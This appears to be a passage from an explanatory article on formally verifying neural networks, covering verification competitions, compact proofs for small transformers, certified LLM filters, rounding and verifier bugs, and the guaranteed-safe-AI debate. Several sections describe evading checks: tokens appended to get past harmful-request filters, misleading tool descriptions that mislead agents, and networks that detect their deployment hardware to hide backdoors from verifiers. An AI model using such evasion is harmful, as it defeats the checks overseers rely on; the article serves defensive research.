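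The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each range in two gives 4 boxes for two variables and 4,096 for twelve. Dividing each range into ten gives 10¹² boxes for twelve variables. A coarse grid keeps the number manageable but limits how finely the policy can adapt to the state.

Tian and colleagues report verification up to 438 times as fast as for ordinary networks, with much less error and comparable performance. On a system with 12 state variables, they verified up to seven times as many steps as leading tools did with ordinary policies. These are their best results, so typical gains are probably smaller.

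### Vision transformers and a very large image network

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. To compute how much each part of the input should influence every other part, their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If the two quantities have ranges of widths w and v, a single linear lower bound on their product can be too low by as much as w·v. Each attention score adds up many such products, and the softmax function then applies exponentials and a division to the scores. Errors from one layer widen the ranges of the quantities that the next layer multiplies.

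The transformers in the 2025 verification competition were therefore tiny. Kaulen and colleagues list two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three, that classify small colour images. The benchmark's designers used fewer layers and attention heads because larger models would have been too hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which multiplies by fixed numbers after training.

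The two models classify about 60 and 62 per cent of the test images correctly. The slightly more accurate one was trained with a small interval-based term in its loss, but it also has an extra layer and saw smaller disturbances in training, so these figures don't isolate the interval term's effect on accuracy. The specification allows each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest possible step in an ordinary digital image. The leading tool still settled only 62.5 per cent of the instances, from which the designers had removed images that were easy to attack or to prove.

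The same tool solved every instance for the competition's image classifier with 138 million parameters. The specifications for this network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only a few inputs can change, few neurons are unstable, and the number of parameters mainly affects how long each bound takes to compute. We therefore can't infer from these results that tools could handle a transformer of the same size whose entire input is uncertain.

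### Shorter proofs about small transformers

Another line of research proves how well a transformer performs on average over all its inputs, rather than in the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small transformers that return the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove their accuracy is to run the model on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four and about 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

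A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. For example, if the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, the proof can check how strongly the weights favour larger numbers and bound everything else that might interfere. One calculation then covers many lists, but the bound is looser because the proof must use the worst-case interference for the whole group, even if few or none of the lists produce it.

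Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was what they call structureless error, the small part of the weights that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose 100 such errors each shift a score by 0.01, up or down. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 1. The errors compound as the output of one part of the model passes through the next.

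Later work extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the ReLU layer of small transformers that add numbers modulo a fixed value. They looked for a bound that could be computed in time proportional to the number of parameters, without checking every neuron on every input.

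These proofs cover real trained models, but the tasks are small enough for a computer to check every answer. The proofs also bound accuracy, so a model with a proved accuracy of 95 per cent may still fail badly on the remaining 5 per cent of cases, and an opponent who can choose the input would choose one of those.

### What exists for language-model agents

No language-model agent seems to have a certified bound that covers every permitted run, as the braking car does. Such an agent combines all the difficulties above. It is a large transformer, it picks each word or word fragment (a token) from a long list, and everything it writes becomes part of its next input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The tools it uses, such as websites and other programs, have no equations that a verifier could bound. Many requirements, such as never helping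 with a crime, have no precise definition that could serve as a margin.

Existing guarantees are narrower. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for a filter that detects harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get past such filters by appending meaningless tokens to a request. The method, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the original request and every shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them.

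If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The method therefore blocks every such attack on any request that the filter would catch without the added tokens. This worst-case guarantee covers an enormous number of possible endings and doesn't require bounds on the network inside the filter. It applies only to detecting requests with added tokens, not to reworded requests or to anything the agent does after the filter lets a request through. Checking more versions also raises the chance of blocking a harmless request.

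ToolCert (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) comes closer to an agent's actions by testing how a language model chooses which external tool to use for a task. An attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and improves them after seeing what the agent chose. ToolCert runs many such trials, counts how often the agent still picks a correct tool, and computes a high-confidence lower bound on the probability that it does. Under some attacks, this bound fell close to zero.

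The bound applies to the tasks and the attacker that ToolCert samples from. A more capable attacker could push the true probability below it, just as a trained opponent can find failures that a million random tests miss. The certificate is a statistical test of one kind of decision and doesn't bound the worst thing the agent could do with the tool it chooses.

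## What a certificate guarantees

A proof about the braking car covers every permitted case, but only in a mathematical model. To rely on it for a real car, we have to assume that the car's chip computes what the proof describes, that the verifier has no serious bugs, that the equations match the real motion, and that the margin measures what people care about. Each of these assumptions has failed in documented cases.

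### Rounding

Most verifiers model a network in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, the next number that can be stored after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218.

Suppose that a network computes

f(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ for x between 0 and 1.2,

and the specification is f ≤ 1.5. In exact arithmetic f(x) = x, so the specification holds with a margin of 0.3. In single precision, the input 1.1 gives a sum of 16,777,217.1, which the chip rounds to 16,777,218, so the output is 2 and the specification fails. Double precision, or subtracting the two large numbers first, gives 1.1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies precision and the order of operations as the main ways in which a deployed network can differ from the one a verifier analysed.

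An attacker can exploit this difference. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. They also designed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, combined very large and very small numbers to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that detect the precision or order of operations on the machine where they are deployed and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks fooled every verifier tested.

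Rounding matters much less for an ordinary controller with a comfortable margin. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron adds 21 terms whose absolute values total 100, the rounding error is at most about 0.0001. Later layers and later steps can amplify this error, but it is unlikely to use up a margin of a metre. Rounding matters much more for a proof that relies on a margin of 10⁻⁶.

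The usual remedy is outward rounding: the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This takes extra computation and is harder to do on graphics processors. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors.

Outward rounding protects against the verifier's own rounding errors, but not necessarily against those of the deployed network. In the example, a double-precision verifier with outward rounding would prove an upper bound just above 1.2, although the deployed network can output 2. To cover the deployed network, the verifier has to allow for the rounding error of every operation on the chip, in every order the chip might perform them, which makes the bounds looser.

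### Bugs in the verifier

Even if a method is sound, the program that implements it can have a bug. Such bugs are hard to notice because, if one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou claimed to have proved every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. The organisers later found that these claims were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

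Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built test cases with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to classify everything around those inputs correctly. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and discarded the cases in which an attack found a failure. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. If a verifier certifies that one of these cases contains no failure, the certificate is wrong.

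| Verifier | False proofs | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so it computed wrong bounds for windows that overlap. Its developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

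The shared bug shows that agreement between tools can be weaker evidence than it seems. CROWN-Reach, which verifies closed loops, also uses auto_LiRPA, so an error in that library could affect its results.

Passing the test is also limited evidence, since a tool that never claims a proof would pass. Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore added an equal number of ordinary cases to those with hidden counterexamples, so that developers would not know the answers in advance. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25 per cent of the ordinary cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 45 per cent when it split neurons. In the 2025 competition, developers could know the answers in advance, because the public description of the test stated that every instance had a counterexample.

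A competition can also reward unproved answers. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and then uses local search to find more extreme values. If the most extreme values it finds satisfy the specification, it reports that the specification holds. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". None of the 204 that it gave in 2026 is a certificate, although Ladner and colleagues list only two incorrect results for SobolBox, which is a good record for a testing tool.

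### Proofs that another program can check

People can place less trust in a verifier if it writes a proof log that a separate, much simpler program checks. For branch-and-bound, the log contains the tree of splits and the multipliers that prove each leaf. The checker uses exact fractions to recompute each leaf's bound from its multipliers, and confirms that the leaves cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or multipliers, so the checker can be short enough for people to inspect closely.

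Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Each verifier needs its own code to produce the log, and the logs can be very large. In CT-BaB's tests, the proof for the partly observed drone visited 2.7 billion regions, so its log would take up 270 gigabytes at only 100 bytes per region.

The checker also has to interpret the network correctly. If it shared auto_LiRPA's assumption about average pooling, it would accept the false proofs. A proof log in exact arithmetic also doesn't cover rounding on the deployed chip unless the proof accounts for it.

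### When the model differs from the world

The LSNC benchmark, on the stability of a drone's controller, uses a simplified model of the drone. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a small ReLU network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, replaces the real equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines that many tools handle poorly. A proof on this benchmark therefore shows that the Lyapunov function V decreases along the motion the network predicts, but the real drone may move differently.

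A bound on the model's error can repair such a proof. Suppose that the predicted next state is always within e of the true one, and that V has Lipschitz constant K. If the proof shows that V falls by a fraction κ at each predicted step, then for the real system

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + K·e.

With κ = 0.1, K = 2 and e = 0.001, V falls towards K·e/κ = 0.02, and below that level the proof no longer guarantees a decrease. A model error ten times as large would raise this level to 0.2. The proved region must also leave enough room at its edges for the error.

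The bound e has to hold at every state, so a small average error on test data isn't enough. If the true equations are known, a verifier can bound the difference between them and the network. If only measurements are available, someone has to assume how the system behaves between them. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, assume a known Lipschitz constant for the true function. In the simplest version of this idea, the learned function matches the true one at a measured point p, and the error elsewhere is at most

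(K₁ + K₂)·‖x − p‖,

where K₁ and K₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the true and learned functions.

If K₁ + K₂ = 3, a measurement within 0.01 of every state limits the error to 0.03. With six state variables that each range from 0 to 1, this takes 50⁶, or about 16 billion, measurements. Like a grid of tests, these measurements can't prove K₁. An earlier version of the method gave error bounds that failed up to 8.2 per cent of the time. The new version removed those failures, but in an experiment where several agents had to avoid each other, the average collision rate fell only from 1.8 to 1.1 per cent.

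Cameras are even harder to model, because no simple equation describes the images a camera will record. In one competition benchmark, a controller uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The benchmark's designers put a trained image generator in front of the controller, with two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but it may not cover real images that show fog or another aircraft.

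Sometimes researchers change a system to make it easier to verify. A benchmark on database indexes began with a tree of networks, where the first network chooses which one runs next. Few verification tools supported this selection step, so the designers trained one larger network instead. A proof about the larger network doesn't apply to the original tree.

### Time steps and delays

Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps, as the ARCH-COMP conversion does with Euler's method, can also make a false claim look true. Suppose x starts at 1 and changes at the rate −x. After one second its true value is about 0.37, but a single one-second Euler step gives 0. The discrete model therefore satisfies the claim that x is below 0.1 after one second, even though the continuous system does not. Smaller steps reduce this error, but a proof about the continuous system still needs a bound on the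 error that remains.

immrax makes the opposite simplification by updating commands continuously, where the benchmarks of Sasaki and colleagues hold each one fixed until the next decision. Suppose that x changes at the rate u and the policy is u = −25x. With continuous updates, x quickly falls to zero. If the policy holds each command for 0.1 seconds, as in the cruise-control benchmark, then

x(t + 0.1) = x(t) − 2.5x(t) = −1.5x(t),

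and x grows by half at every decision. On cruise control, three other tools found proofs with the commands held fixed, so immrax's conclusion is probably right there. Its proof alone wouldn't establish that.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can check some of its assumptions while it runs. For the braking car, a monitor could compare the measured positions and speeds with the reachable set computed for that moment. If the measurements fall outside the set by more than the sensors' error, at least one assumption is wrong, and a simpler backup controller can take over and brake hard.

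This helps only if hard braking is still safe when the monitor raises the alarm, which needs a separate proof. The lead car may already have braked harder than the model allowed, so the original policy has to leave extra distance. A monitor that reacts to smaller differences will raise the alarm earlier but will also raise more false alarms.

### Proofs of the wrong property

A correct proof may not establish what people want to know. The VerticalCAS benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, but the specification checks only their vertical distance during the first ten seconds. The period a proof covers therefore ends 15 seconds before a collision becomes possible. A violation of the specification isn't a near mid-air collision either, because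 the aircraft are still far apart horizontally.

The printed description of the benchmark also contains errors. It lists the climb rates the policy can advise as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, both faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute, which makes the lower rate 25 feet per second. A tool that used the printed unit would model a pilot who keeps accelerating and never reaches the advised rate.

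A missing pair of brackets can have a similar effect. Manganaris and colleagues give an example in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ⇒ means "implies". A robot must never enter a conference room when the room is busy, and they write this as

□ busy ⇒ not in the room.

By the usual convention, the □ in "□ busy ⇒ not in the room" applies only to "busy", so the formula means that if the room is always busy, the robot isn't in it at the start. A robot that starts outside and walks in during a meeting satisfies this. The intended formula is □(busy ⇒ not in the room).

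Language is difficult to verify because a verifier needs numbers. Part of the safeNLP benchmark tests whether a classifier recognises when a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Its designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but the box may leave out other rewordings of the same question and include sentences with a different meaning.

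Engineers can test a specification on runs they have already judged good or bad. They can also look for specifications that hold only because their condition is never met. For example, "If the alarm sounds, the car brakes" is true of a car whose alarm never sounds. These checks take people's time and can find mistakes, but no verifier can prove that a formula matches what its writer meant.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

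*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

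They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for systems whose rare failures could be catastrophic. Advanced AI could help write the models and find the proofs, and people wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a simple program could check the result. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest having AI turn what a network has learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. That could avoid the need for tight bounds on a large transformer.

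In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people worry about are physical. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in the human body, and biology is far from having one. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. Dickson also doubts that AI will solve these problems soon enough to help, and notes that someone would have to keep inspecting the physical equipment to check that it still matches the proof.

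Nora Ammann (2025), who co-wrote the framework, answers some of these points in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A guarantee is always relative to a world model, which can be limited to one area of use and can include uncertainty. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that might. David Manheim (2024), in an essay on self-driving cars, defends proofs that state their assumptions. His example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) that includes a formula for a safe following distance.

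That formula also shows what such assumptions cost. Suppose that two cars travel at 30 m/s, and the driver behind takes half a second to react, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. If the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², the safe distance is

30·0.5 + ½·2·0.5² + 31²/(2·5) − 30²/(2·8) ≈ 55 m.

If the car in front could stop instantly, for instance by hitting a lorry, the last term would disappear and the distance would be about 111 m. The first guarantee fails in such a crash, and the second requires a gap that few drivers could keep on a busy road.

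Every world model involves the same trade-off. A model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to include what really happens, but engineers can prove less with it. They have good equations and decades of measurements for cars and power grids, so a useful compromise seems possible there. But nobody has a precise definition of harm, or a model known to include every important effect, for an AI that persuades people or designs organisms. Ammann's reply is therefore convincing for AI confined to well-understood tasks, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection for general-purpose agents.

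The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme based on this approach, Safeguarded AI, in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the framework, founded LawZero in 2025 to develop an AI that would estimate how likely another system's action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Such an estimate isn't a proof unless someone can also bound its error. Checkable certificates are not yet standard even for small networks, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the verification competition as a longer-term goal.
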